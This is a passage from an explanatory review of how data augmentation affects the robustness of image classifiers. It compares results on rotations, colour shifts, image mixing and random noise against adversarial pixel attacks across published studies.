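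| ImageNet, augmented | 66.0% | 68.6% | 50.6% | 66.1% | 32.9% |

Augmentation nearly stops the attacker on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it raises accuracy under attack by 56 points, which the paper's introduction calls marginal, but the attacker still fools the network on four images in ten. On ImageNet the gain is only 1.5 points. Testing the augmented CIFAR-10 network only on random transformations would miss its remaining weakness, because it does slightly better on them than on unaltered images.

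The pattern is the same for an attacker who can rotate but not shift. Augmentation raised grid accuracy from 71.0% to 98.2% on MNIST, from 24.7% to 76.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 45.0% to 47.3% on ImageNet.

The ImageNet figures slightly understate how much augmentation helped, because the augmented network was ten points less accurate on unaltered images. Of the images each network classified correctly when unaltered, the combined grid attack fooled the standard network on 59% and the augmented network on 50%.

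The gradient attack works well on pixels but poorly on rotations and shifts. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, it did no more damage than a single random rotation and shift. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. Searching the full range of angles and horizontal and vertical shifts works much better, and it takes little compute because there are only these three parameters.

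### Why random draws leave gaps

The augmented CIFAR-10 network fails on about 9% of random draws, but 41% of images fail on at least one of the 775 settings in the attacker's grid. The attacker therefore gains by choosing the setting, which would not be true if the same 9% of images failed at every angle. The failures are not independent across settings either, because a 9% chance of failure at each of 775 settings would break practically every image.

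Engstrom and colleagues also mapped which angles fooled the networks for 50 random images from each data set. The bad angles were scattered rather than grouped at the far end of the range, so a network might recognise an image at 10 and 14 degrees but get it wrong at 12. Most images had only a few bad settings, though a significant minority failed on at least a fifth of the settings tested. When an image has only a few isolated bad settings, a random draw during training will usually miss them.

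Part of the remaining weakness comes from seemingly irrelevant details of the transformation, such as what fills the image's edges. A CIFAR-10 network trained with black borders had 59.9% grid accuracy when the attacker's rotations also left black borders, but 40.6% when a mirrored copy of the image filled the edges. Training on both kinds of border gave 57.0% with black borders and 52.6% with mirrored ones. Lost corners are not the main cause of the weakness. When the researchers put each CIFAR-10 image on a larger black canvas, so that no transformation could cut anything off, the augmented network's grid accuracy was still only 63.6%.

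### Training on the worst of ten draws

One remedy is to train on the transformations that the model handles worst. A full grid search at every training step would be far too slow, so Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random transformations of each image and trained on the one with the highest loss. This took about six times as long as standard training and raised grid accuracy to 97.3% on MNIST, 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet.

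Suppose the network fails on 5% of the settings for some training image. A single random draw finds a failure 5% of the time, and the rest of the time the network trains on a case it already handles. Ten draws include at least one failure about 40% of the time, and the network then trains on that failure. Worst-of-10 training is therefore a rough form of adversarial training that uses ten random draws instead of PGD.

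On ImageNet, random augmentation lowered accuracy on unaltered images by ten points, while worst-of-10 training used the same range of transformations and did not lower it (76.1%, against 76.0% for the standard network). Something other than the difficulty of learning rotations must have reduced the augmented network's accuracy, so the 20-point gap between the two methods may exaggerate the benefit of choosing bad cases.

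Voting at test time also helps. The classifier makes several copies of the image, rotates each by up to 15 degrees and shifts it by up to 5%, then returns the most common label. This raised the augmented networks' grid accuracy from 58.9% to 69.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.9% to 44.5% on ImageNet. Voting should help if bad angles are scattered, because most angles near a bad one are then good. It did little for the standard CIFAR-10 network, which reached only 7.9%, and it made the standard MNIST network worse. The best combination, worst-of-10 training with voting, reached 81.5% on CIFAR-10 and 56.5% on ImageNet. These are measured accuracies without a proof, whereas voting over copies with random noise can guarantee safety within a radius.

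### Penalising inconsistent predictions

Ordinary augmentation asks the network to label each transformed copy correctly, but never compares its answers on two copies of the same image. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, added a penalty for disagreement. Writing $p_\theta(x)$ for the network's predicted probabilities and $t(x)$ for a transformed copy, one version of their training loss is

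$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(t(x)),\, p_\theta(x)\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two predictions agree and grows as they move apart, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. They used the same attack range and grid as Engstrom and colleagues, and also tested on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

| Transformations in training | Penalty | CIFAR-10 grid accuracy | SVHN grid accuracy |
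|---|---|---|---|
| One random draw | no | 58.3% | 82.6% |
| One random draw | yes | 73.5% | 90.7% |
| Worst of 10 draws | no | 71.2% | 90.4% |
| Worst of 10 draws | yes | 77.5% | 92.7% |

Training on random draws with the penalty did slightly better than training on the worst of ten draws without it, and took much less computation. Yang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by its grid accuracy on the test set, which slightly inflates the accuracy in the penalised rows, but the penalty helped over a wide range of $\lambda$ values. A finer grid of 7,500 settings lowered accuracy only slightly, so the attack is about as strong as it needs to be.

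They also proved that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, any classifier that minimises the average loss gives the same output for every rotated version of an image, and also minimises the worst-case loss. The proof assumes that each image belongs to exactly one set of rotated versions, that the label is the same throughout the set, and that the data include every version in it. Under these conditions, random augmentation would stop the rotating attacker completely, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. So the gap between 58% and 90% on CIFAR-10 must come from limited data and imperfect training, or from the assumptions failing. The proof doesn't carry over to pixel attacks, because the sets of allowed changes around different images can overlap.

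A network with symmetry built in still needs this training. Yang and colleagues tested one designed to take account of quarter turns, shifts and mirror images. Adding random rotations to standard augmentation raised its grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 16.9% to 71.6%.

### Twenty-four transformations

*Beyond Lp Norms*, by Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, reports better results for random augmentation. The study tested networks against 24 transformations, including rotation, shear, blur, noise, contrast, snow and fog. For each image, the attacker tried 50 random settings of one transformation and kept the most damaging. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training on random rotations raised accuracy against the rotating attacker from 50% to 82.7%. With a separate network trained for each transformation, the average gain across all 24 was 42.6 points. Training on one random draw per image gave similar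 robust accuracy to training on the worst of ten, with a sixth of the computation.

On the full ImageNet, a single network trained on all 24 transformations averaged 50.0% accuracy against the attacks, compared with 21.4% for the baseline. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 68.4% to 71.8%.

Much of the apparent conflict with Engstrom and colleagues comes from the baseline. Sehwag and colleagues compared augmentation with no augmentation, whereas Engstrom's standard ImageNet network had already trained on random crops, which shift the image. Without the crops, its accuracy under the grid attack was 16.5%, so random rotations and shifts doubled it. An attack that tries fifty random transformations is also weaker than one that tries a grid of 775. Ten classes give a network fewer ways to be wrong than a thousand, which may be why random draws were nearly as good as the worst of ten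 draws in the ten-class comparison.

The protection was mostly limited to similar changes. On ImageNet, training on one geometric transformation raised accuracy against the other geometric ones by 10 points on average, but by only 2 points against noise and not at all against weather effects. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) reports a similar pattern without an attacker. Networks trained to ignore rotation and shear also became less sensitive to flips, but training networks to ignore flips did not make them less sensitive to rotation and shear.

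### Colour shifts, and networks trained on pixel attacks

Colour shifts are an even smaller family of transformations. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, changed the hue and saturation of every pixel in an image by the same amounts and left the brightness channel alone. Their attacker tried up to 1,000 random pairs of shifts per image, starting with small changes in saturation, and stopped at the first that fooled the network. A standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. The network misclassified more than 14% of images on the first try, which changed only the hue.

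Training on random colour shifts raised accuracy against this attack to 69.1%, compared with 89.9% on unaltered images. As with rotation, augmentation removed most of the damage, but an attacker searching over two numbers could still find many errors.

A hue attack also works on larger images. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) used gradient steps on hue alone to reduce a standard ImageNet network's accuracy from 76.1% to 50.9%. They also compared random with worst-case training on CIFAR-10, against an attacker who combined changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. They started with a network that already resisted pixel attacks. Further training on a stored set of randomly altered images gave 47.5% accuracy under attack, and training on freshly computed worst cases gave 67.8%. Ordinary augmentation draws new alterations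 on every pass, so it might have done better than the stored set.

Adversarial training on pixels is no substitute for either kind of augmentation. Engstrom and colleagues ran their grid attack on networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. Accuracy was 6.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.8% for the standard network, and 1.2% on MNIST, compared with 26.0%. When they combined pixel changes with rotations and shifts, the drops in accuracy roughly added up. The ℓ∞-trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 8.4% against the colour attack of Hosseini and Poovendran. Conversely, the network that Sehwag and colleagues trained on physical transformations scored 0% against tiny pixel changes.

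### Does the learned invariance reach new objects?

A network trained on random rotations could learn that rotation never matters, or it could learn what each familiar kind of object looks like at each angle. Both reduce the training loss equally, because the loss is computed only on training images. But a network that learned the second way would fail at some angles on unfamiliar test images.

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) shifted ImageNet pictures by a single pixel and counted how often the network's answer changed. The networks had trained on random crops, so they had seen each training picture in many positions. The answer almost never changed for test pictures that closely resembled training pictures, but it changed up to 30% of the time for unusual ones, such as a dog photographed at a distance among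 other objects. These shifts were not chosen to cause errors, so an attacker who could choose the shift could change the answer more often.

In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested rotation on handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They turned each image once by a random angle and thinned out the classes until the largest had 4,828 images and the smallest had five. The trained networks gave steady predictions under rotation for characters from large classes, but much less steady ones for characters from small classes. Showing the rare characters more often helped only partly. The experiment differed from the usual form of augmentation, which would also have supplied new rotated copies of the rare characters. But even with thousands of rotated examples from other classes, the networks did not fully learn to ignore angle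 in the small ones.

Some evidence, however, suggests that networks can learn to tolerate rotation. *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021) trained networks on transformed views of synthetic 3D objects, then tested whether they could match new objects from unseen classes, choosing from five options. Accuracy was about 90% for rotation, scale, shift, brightness and contrast, and about 70% for changes of viewpoint. As few as 50 training objects from ten classes were enough. But matching one of five objects is easier than giving the same label at every angle an attacker might try, so a network could pass this test and still fail at scattered angles.

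Training on ordinary photographs doesn't make networks invariant to rotation. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos compared trained and untrained networks and found that ImageNet training made them less invariant to rotation but more invariant to shifts and colour changes. Most photographs are upright, so orientation is a useful clue to what they show.

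### Tests on recent vision models

Vision models trained on much larger datasets are still sensitive to simple transformations. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2 families, which turn an image into a list of numbers that other programs use. They varied nine image properties, including brightness, contrast and blur, and measured how far apart the outputs for versions of the same image could get. They judged the models generally non-robust. One kind of blur cut the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier built on such a model by 9.4%.

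*What DINO saw* (2026) measured how well a simple classifier on top of DINOv2 could outline objects. Its overlap with the true outlines, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.762 to 0.456 when the image was rotated by 90 degrees. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether models that handle both images and text could tell if one character was a rotated copy of another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model since superseded, did markedly worse on unfamiliar scripts than on familiar ones. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, recognised no true matches even after seeing worked examples.

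These tests use fixed or evenly spaced changes, with rotations well beyond 30 degrees. None searches for the worst small rotation for each image, so they cannot show whether newer models have narrowed the gap between random and worst-case accuracy that Engstrom and colleagues measured.

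## Does image augmentation protect against small pixel changes?

Newer augmentation methods are a harder test of the geometric argument than rotations and colour shifts, because they blend, cut and distort images in far more varied ways. Some of them greatly reduce errors on damaged images, but they help only slightly against pixel attacks and sometimes make models more vulnerable.

### Fewer errors on damaged images, almost as many under attack

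In *PIXMIX*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) measured both kinds of robustness on the same networks. Their method, PixMix, builds on the earlier AugMix, which makes several copies of a photograph, alters each with random operations such as rotating it or reducing the number of colour levels, and blends the copies into one image. AugMix uses up to nine operations per image.

PixMix mixes training photographs with pictures from outside the training set. Half of the time, it first applies one random operation to the photograph. It then does zero to four rounds of mixing. Each round combines the current image with either a freshly altered copy of the photograph or a picture from a fixed collection, by adding or multiplying the two with random weights. The collection holds 14,230 fractals from an art website and 4,700 "feature visualisations", which are images computed to excite particular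 units of a neural network. These pictures belong to no class, so the mixture keeps the photograph's label.

Besides AugMix and Mixup, the comparison included three popular methods. Cutout blanks out a square patch of the image. CutMix fills the patch with part of another image and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. AutoAugment searches for the sequence of operations that gives the best accuracy on held-out images. The baseline network trained with random crops and flips. The attacker used 20 steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit.

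| Training | CIFAR-10 error, unaltered | CIFAR-10 error, 15 corruptions | CIFAR-10 error, attack | CIFAR-100 error, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.4% | 26.4% | 91.3% | 96.8% |
| Cutout | 3.6% | 25.9% | 96.0% | 98.5% |
| Mixup | 4.2% | 21.0% | 93.3% | 97.4% |
| CutMix | 4.0% | 26.5% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| AutoAugment | 3.9% | 22.2% | 95.1% | 98.1% |
| AugMix | 4.3% | 12.4% | 86.8% | 95.6% |
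| PixMix | 4.2% | 9.5% | 82.1% | 92.9% |

On CIFAR-10, PixMix removed 64% of the baseline's errors on corrupted images but only 10% of its errors under attack. Accuracy under attack doubled from 8.7% to 17.9%, but the attack still fooled the network on more than four images in five. A stronger attack might lower the 17.9% further. On ImageNet, accuracy under the same attack fell to zero for every method tested.

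Cutout, Mixup, CutMix and AutoAugment all made the network more accurate on unaltered images and less accurate under attack. Cutout had the lowest error on unaltered images and the highest error under attack. AugMix may be slightly better than its row in the table indicates, because Hendrycks and colleagues left out its penalty for inconsistent predictions, which needs at least three times as much memory.

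In further tests on CIFAR-100, PixMix reduced corruption error even when it gave almost no protection against attack. When it mixed each photograph only with altered copies of itself, corruption error fell from the baseline's 50.0% to 34.1%, most of the way to the full method's 30.5%, but error under attack was 96.7%, compared with the baseline's 96.8%. The small gain against attack therefore depended on mixing in outside pictures, and it varied with the pictures used. Error under attack was 91.5% with feature visualisations alone and 95.5% with fractals alone. With an older collection of black-and-white fractals it was 98.2%, worse than the baseline, although corruption error was still only 33.9%.

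The lowest error under attack, 90.6%, came from recomputing the feature visualisations for the current network during training. These visualisations may have been the most useful ingredient against attack. They are also the ingredient most similar to an attack, because computing them, like running PGD, involves adjusting pixels to push a network's activity in a chosen direction.

Adversarial robustness and corruption robustness can also move in opposite directions. An ImageNet network trained on ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 scored 92.6 on the corruption benchmark, where lower is better, compared with 78.2 for the baseline. Much of this gap probably comes from its higher error on clean photographs, which was 45.5% compared with 23.9% for the baseline.

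### Why do some augmentations make attacks easier?

Mixup's effect on robustness has been disputed since the method appeared. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* found that Mixup made CIFAR-10 networks easier to attack. It tested ResNet-50 networks, each trained with a single augmentation method. The probability of altering a training image ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with three networks trained at each setting. The four PGD attacks combined ℓ2 limits of 0.25 or 0.5 with 10 or 100 steps.

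Mixup made the classifier significantly more vulnerable to all four attacks. "Classical" augmentation (flips, crops, rotations of up to 2 degrees and mild changes in brightness, contrast and saturation) gave the lowest error on unattacked images and left the classifier much less vulnerable than Mixup did. Training images from a generative network hardly changed the error on unattacked images, but they also left the classifier less vulnerable than Mixup did.

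These differences were clearest under the 10-step attacks and shrank as the attacks got stronger, because every network became vulnerable. Under 100 steps of the ℓ2 attack, error also rose with the share of classically augmented images, though more slowly than with Mixup. An advantage that shrinks when the attack runs for more steps is weak evidence that errors have moved farther from the image, because part of the advantage may only mean that the errors took longer to find.

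The study also drew 1,000 random points at a fixed distance from each test image and counted how often the prediction changed. Predictions changed most often in networks trained with Mixup. Mixup therefore made predictions less stable under small random changes, even without an attacker.

Several earlier papers had reported the opposite, that Mixup and CutMix improve adversarial robustness. Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, looked for the cause of the conflict and noticed that the earlier experiments had always combined Mixup or CutMix with classical augmentation, usually at one fixed probability, and had sometimes added adversarial training as well. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without adversarial examples, and tested each method alone and in combination. They chose very small attack limits,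 0.1 in ℓ2 or 1/255 in ℓ∞, that were just large enough to show differences between the networks.

| Method | Robustness when used alone | Robustness when combined with classical augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Classical (flips, rotation, colour changes) | much better | – |
| Mixup | much worse | slightly better |
| Manifold Mixup (blends internal activity instead of pixels) | much worse | slightly better |
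| CutMix | much worse | slightly better |
| Cutout | slightly worse | much better |

All comparisons are with a network trained without augmentation. Mixup and CutMix improved on that network only when combined with classical augmentation, and the combination did worse than classical augmentation alone. The gain that papers have credited to Mixup probably came from flips and rotations. The PixMix results fit this explanation, since its baseline already used crops and flips, and Mixup and CutMix did worse than that baseline. But an attack of 1/255 is an eighth of the usual size, so doing much better against it doesn't mean that classical augmentation gives useful protection.

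To look for a mechanism, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues compared augmented images with two kinds of data built by Ilyas and colleagues, one dominated by fragile features and the other by robust ones. Mixup and CutMix images were the closest to the fragile set, and classically augmented images were the farthest from it. This result is only suggestive because it depends on how a separate network measures similarity. Mixup's labels may also contribute. A blend of 90% dog and 10% horse is labeled in those proportions, which trains a network to respond to faint traces of a horse, and an attacker's perturbation is also a faint trace of another class.

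### Mixed labels and weak attacks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Many*, tested a larger CIFAR-10 network and found that Mixup helped a little. Accuracy under PGD was 0.43% without augmentation and 6.22% with Mixup. Seven other methods, including AutoAugment, AugMix and one that generates images with a diffusion model, scored between 0.80% and 4.89%. Two hybrids of Mixup and CutMix did best among the existing methods, at 12.79% and 13.73%. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, however, Mixup lowered accuracy under PGD from 9.78% to 1.36%.

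Wang and colleagues attribute Mixup's gain in accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 mainly to its soft labels, which spread probability over more than one class. With hard labels, a Mixup network's accuracy under attack fell from 21.14% to 3.91%, below the 4.60% of a network without augmentation. Soft labels also raised this accuracy from 6.37% to 43.48% for RandAugment, a simpler relative of AutoAugment, and from 3.75% to 44.15% for AugMix.

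Those large gains match the paper's results for the weaker, one-step fast gradient sign attack. Soft labels make a network less confident, which can weaken the gradient that a one-step attack follows even if the decision boundary does not move. The PGD results also need caution, because most networks in the study were more accurate on CIFAR-100 under PGD than under the one-step attack (15.15% against 7.53% with Mixup, for example). More search steps at the same limit on pixel changes should not make an attack weaker, so the PGD attack may have used a smaller limit or searched badly.

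Wang and colleagues train a second network to produce perturbations that raise classifiers' loss, then add those perturbations to the training images. This is a form of training on precomputed attacks rather than random augmentation. The method scored 48.83% under PGD on CIFAR-10.

The gap between accuracy and security matters most in systems that someone has a reason to attack, such as vein scanners, which identify people from the blood vessels in a hand. Few images are available to train these scanners, so augmentation is attractive. In *AGVBench*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared 30 augmentation methods on five sets of palm and finger images. On one palm set, Mixup raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 71.45% to 95.27%. Across the benchmark, methods that mix images generally gave the best recognition, but models trained with them were often vulnerable to attack. Choosing an augmentation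 by accuracy alone could therefore make a scanner easier to fool.

### Do wider rotations make pixel attacks easier?

Engstrom and colleagues found that training on pixel attacks gives little protection against rotation. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) go further in *Can we have it all?*, arguing that improving either kind of robustness damages the other. They trained networks on random rotations, raising the maximum angle in steps from 0 to 180 degrees in either direction, and attacked each network with PGD on upright test images.

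As the range of rotations used in augmentation widened, predictions became more stable under rotation but less stable under attack. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD attack fell from about 65% with no rotation to 20% with the full range. The average ℓ2 distance from a test image to the decision boundary fell from about 5 to below 4. Networks with built-in symmetry under quarter turns showed the same pattern, as did networks trained on CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the decline was visible only for small attacks. At 8/255, accuracy under attack was already 0.05% without rotations, so it could barely fall further.

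The MNIST result may overstate the conflict. A half turn makes a 6 look like a 9, so training on the full range of rotations gives nearly identical images different labels and forces the decision boundary to pass between them. The task also gets harder on CIFAR-10, where training on the full range cut accuracy on unaltered images from 92.89% to 85.00%. Differences in the augmentation also help to reconcile the result with the studies in which classical augmentation helped a little. One of those studies rotated images by at most 2 degrees, and Kamath's CIFAR-10 networks already used crops and flips before any rotation was added.

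#### A constructed example

Kamath and colleagues also prove that some data sets force a choice. In their construction, an input has one reliable coordinate $x_0$ and $d$ weak ones, and the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The reliable coordinate equals $y$ with probability $p \ge 1/2$ and $-y$ otherwise. The weak coordinates are noisy:

$$x_t \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{2c_t\,y}{\sqrt d},\,1\right), \qquad t = 1,\dots,d,$$

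where $c_1,\dots,c_d$ is a fixed pattern of $+1$s and $-1$s. Each weak coordinate says almost nothing about the label, but a classifier that adds them up with the right signs is about 97% accurate.

A "rotation" shifts the weak coordinates cyclically and leaves $x_0$ in place, like a quarter turn that moves pixels around the centre of an image. The pattern comes from a cyclic code, a set of strings that are all shifted versions of one another. Kamath and colleagues choose a code in which any two strings differ in at least three-eighths of their positions, so a shifted pattern looks quite different from the original. For a suitable $p$, the best classifier for unshifted inputs is at least 97% accurate on them but at most 85% accurate after a shift. A classifier would therefore have to learn robustness to shifts in addition to learning to classify unshifted inputs.

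The attacker may change every coordinate by up to $4/\sqrt d$. With 3,072 weak coordinates this is 0.07, tiny beside the noise, which has a standard deviation of 1. Yet it is enough to move each weak coordinate's average from $2c_ty/\sqrt d$ to $-2c_ty/\sqrt d$, so that together the weak coordinates look exactly like those of the other class. The theorem limits what any classifier can achieve:

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \;\le\; 1 - \frac{1-p}{p}\,\times\,\text{accuracy on randomly shifted inputs}.$$

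If $p$ is 0.6 and a classifier labels 97% of shifted inputs correctly, its accuracy under attack is at most 35%. If $p$ is 0.95, the limit is 95%, which hardly restricts the classifier. The conflict is severe only when the reliable coordinate is a weak predictor of the label.

The theorem gives only limited support for a general conflict between rotation and pixel robustness. The allowed shifts include no shift at all, and the proof applies to each shift separately. So with $p = 0.6$, a classifier that is 97% accurate on unshifted inputs can be at most 35% accurate under attack, even without training on shifts. A classifier that used only $x_0$ would be 60% accurate both on shifted inputs and under attack. The theorem describes a conflict between accuracy and robustness to attack, and accuracy on shifted inputs is one kind of accuracy.

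The shifts in the construction are also unlike real rotations. A shift changes each weak coordinate's average by no more than $4/\sqrt d$, which is within the attacker's limit, whereas rotating a photograph changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255. The theorem proves that data with this conflict exist, but experiments are needed to show whether photographs have it. The paper's *Supplementary Material* acknowledges a gap between the theorem and the gradual decline found in the experiments.

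#### Raising the difficulty in steps

Kamath and colleagues tried to reduce the conflict with a curriculum, or training that starts with easier cases. They trained the network on PGD attacks against randomly rotated images. Each time the learning rate dropped, they widened the rotation range (120, 150, then 180 degrees either way) and raised the attack limit (2/255, 4/255, then 8/255). The table gives CIFAR-10 results for random rather than worst-case rotations at test time.

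| Training | Unaltered | Random rotation up to 180° | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.89% | 33.99% | 0.05% |
| Random rotations | 85.00% | 83.78% | 0.00% |
| PGD | 80.08% | 33.07% | 44.88% |
| PGD, then random rotations | 85.46% | 83.99% | 0.00% |
| Random rotations, then PGD | 81.03% | 33.19% | 45.80% |
| PGD on rotated images, full difficulty throughout | 54.60% | 53.69% | 32.79% |
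| Curriculum | 64.96% | 61.41% | 36.01% |

Training in two stages failed in either order because the second stage erased the gains from the first. A network that resisted nearly 45% of pixel attacks lost all of that robustness after further training on random rotations alone. The curriculum beat training at full difficulty from the start on all three tests, so part of the apparent conflict came from how hard the combined task is to learn. Starting from a network already trained on rotations raised the results a little further, to 63.04% on rotated images and 37.16% under attack. The curriculum's accuracy was still about 9 points lower under attack than with PGD training alone, and 22 points lower on rotated images than with rotation training alone.

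### When ignoring a change is the mistake

All these tests assume that the altered image keeps its label, so an unchanged prediction counts as a success. But a network can also fail by keeping the same prediction when the alteration does change the label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call this excessive invariance. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and a network trained to withstand changes of that size still classifies it as a 3.

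Pixel distance is a poor measure of what people see. Suppose the smallest change that alters an image's human label has size $\epsilon^*$, while some larger changes leave the label alone. A network trained to ignore only changes smaller than $\epsilon^*$ may still react to the larger harmless ones, but if it is trained to ignore larger changes too, it will ignore some that change the label. A distance measure that always matched human labels would avoid both errors, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task.

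The researchers tested this on MNIST, the only image task on which networks withstand large pixel changes. For each of 100 digits, a program found the closest image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then altered the digit to look more like that image, without changing any pixel by more than a set amount (an ℓ∞ limit). Forty people labelled the results. At a limit of 0.4, on pixel values from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37 of the 100 digits. They did so for 88% of the 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand.

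One defended network was proven to have at least 87% accuracy on the test set under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. It agreed with the human labels on only 63% of the computed images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it only guarantees that the prediction stays the same, and many of these images now showed a different digit. Undefended networks did better. At a limit of 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label for 33% of the images whose label had changed, while a network trained with PGD at that limit gave it for none. Only 21 images had changed label at that limit, but in further tests agreement with people kept falling as the training limit grew.

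For photographs, the limits in the experiments above are probably too small to change the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255, three times the usual limit, reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also one of the classes. The high error rates at 2/255 are therefore ordinary adversarial failures, in which the model misclassifies an image whose correct label has not changed.

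Augmentation can reduce excessive invariance if it varies something irrelevant to the label. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well and survives large ℓ∞ changes, but it is a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8 in general. A network that relies on this shortcut can appear very robust. Randomising irrelevant features during training makes such shortcuts less useful. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who slightly rotated and shifted each digit before changing its pixels. These networks agreed with people more often than networks trained on pixel changes alone, but those trained with large pixel limits still did worse than an undefended network.

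## Does robustness to random noise imply robustness to attack?

Rotations, colour shifts and image mixing change a picture in a limited number of ways. Gaussian noise adds an independent, normally distributed amount to every pixel value, so it can move the picture in any direction in pixel space. If the boundary around the images that a model misclassifies is nearly flat, training on such noise should also protect against pixel attacks.

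### How much longer does random noise have to be?

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out the ratio between the random noise that fools a classifier and the shortest change that does. Suppose a two-class classifier computes the score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and changes its answer where the score crosses zero. The shortest change that takes an image $x_0$ to the boundary runs along $w$ and has length

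$$r^* = \frac{|f(x_0)|}{\|w\|}.$$

Now restrict the attacker to an $m$-dimensional subspace $S$ of the $d$-dimensional input space. Only the part of $w$ that lies in $S$, written $P_S w$, still affects the score, so the shortest change becomes

$$r_S = \frac{|f(x_0)|}{\|P_S w\|}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{r_S}{r^*} = \frac{\|w\|}{\|P_S w\|}.$$

If $S$ is random, it captures on average $m/d$ of the squared length of $w$, so the ratio is about $\sqrt{d/m}$. Along a single random direction ($m=1$), the change needed to reach the boundary is about $\sqrt d$ times longer than in the worst case, or 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image. The factor varies a lot between directions because some run almost parallel to the boundary. The variation shrinks as $m$ grows. For $m$ of 250 or more, the squared ratio is between 0.8 and 1.3 times $d/m$ at least 90% of the time.

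Because of the square root, an attacker who controls a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times longer than the shortest one that works with full control. A change of that size may still be invisible in a large photograph.

The relation can fail when the boundary is curved, because noise travels a long way sideways before it reaches the boundary. A sphere of radius $R$ bends away from its tangent plane by about $s^2/2R$ over a sideways distance $s$. For the noise, $s = \sqrt{d/m}\;r^*$, so the bend is small compared with $r^*$ only if $R$ is much larger than $(d/m)\,r^*/2$. The theorem for curved boundaries has a condition of this form. When $m = d/100$, it requires the largest ball that fits against the boundary at its most curved point to have a radius more than 500 times the image's distance from the boundary.

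Fawzi and colleagues couldn't measure this curvature directly, so they tested the prediction. For four image networks, with 1,000 test images per network, they searched random subspaces for the smallest change that fooled the network. For subspaces with 1% of the dimensions, the predicted ratio was 10, and the measured averages ranged from 10.4 to 11.0. Two-dimensional slices through the boundaries looked almost flat, except where the regions of several classes met.

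In another demonstration, they limited the changes to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random sizes and positions. These combinations spanned only one in every 228 dimensions, yet an invisible one made the network label the image "pineapple".

### From an error rate to a distance

Ford and colleagues used the same geometry to infer the distance of the nearest error from the error rate in noise. Add noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of $x_0$, and let the flat boundary lie at distance $D$. A noisy copy is wrong exactly when the noise's component perpendicular to the boundary exceeds $D$. That component is a single normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many dimensions the image has. If $\mu$ is the error rate and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then

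$$\mu = \Phi(-D/\sigma), \qquad\text{so}\qquad D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

If the error rate is 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$, the nearest error is 0.23 away, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is much farther away, at $\sigma\sqrt d = 5.54$. In three dimensions, the same noise would typically have a length of only 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error. High dimension therefore allows an error to be this close to the image even though much larger noise causes errors only 1% of the time.

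| Error rate at σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 |
| 3 in 10 million | 0.50 |

Moving the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.5 therefore means cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to about three in ten million. At that rate, a network would misclassify about three noisy copies in two hundred passes over CIFAR-10. Correct predictions made with low confidence still contribute to the loss, so training continues even when there are no errors, but it has less and less to correct.

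Larger noise makes the same boundary much easier to detect. At $\sigma = 0.4$, a flat boundary at distance 0.5 causes errors on 10.6% of noisy copies. This is consistent with the earlier result that robustness to noise guarantees a useful margin only when the noise vectors are long.

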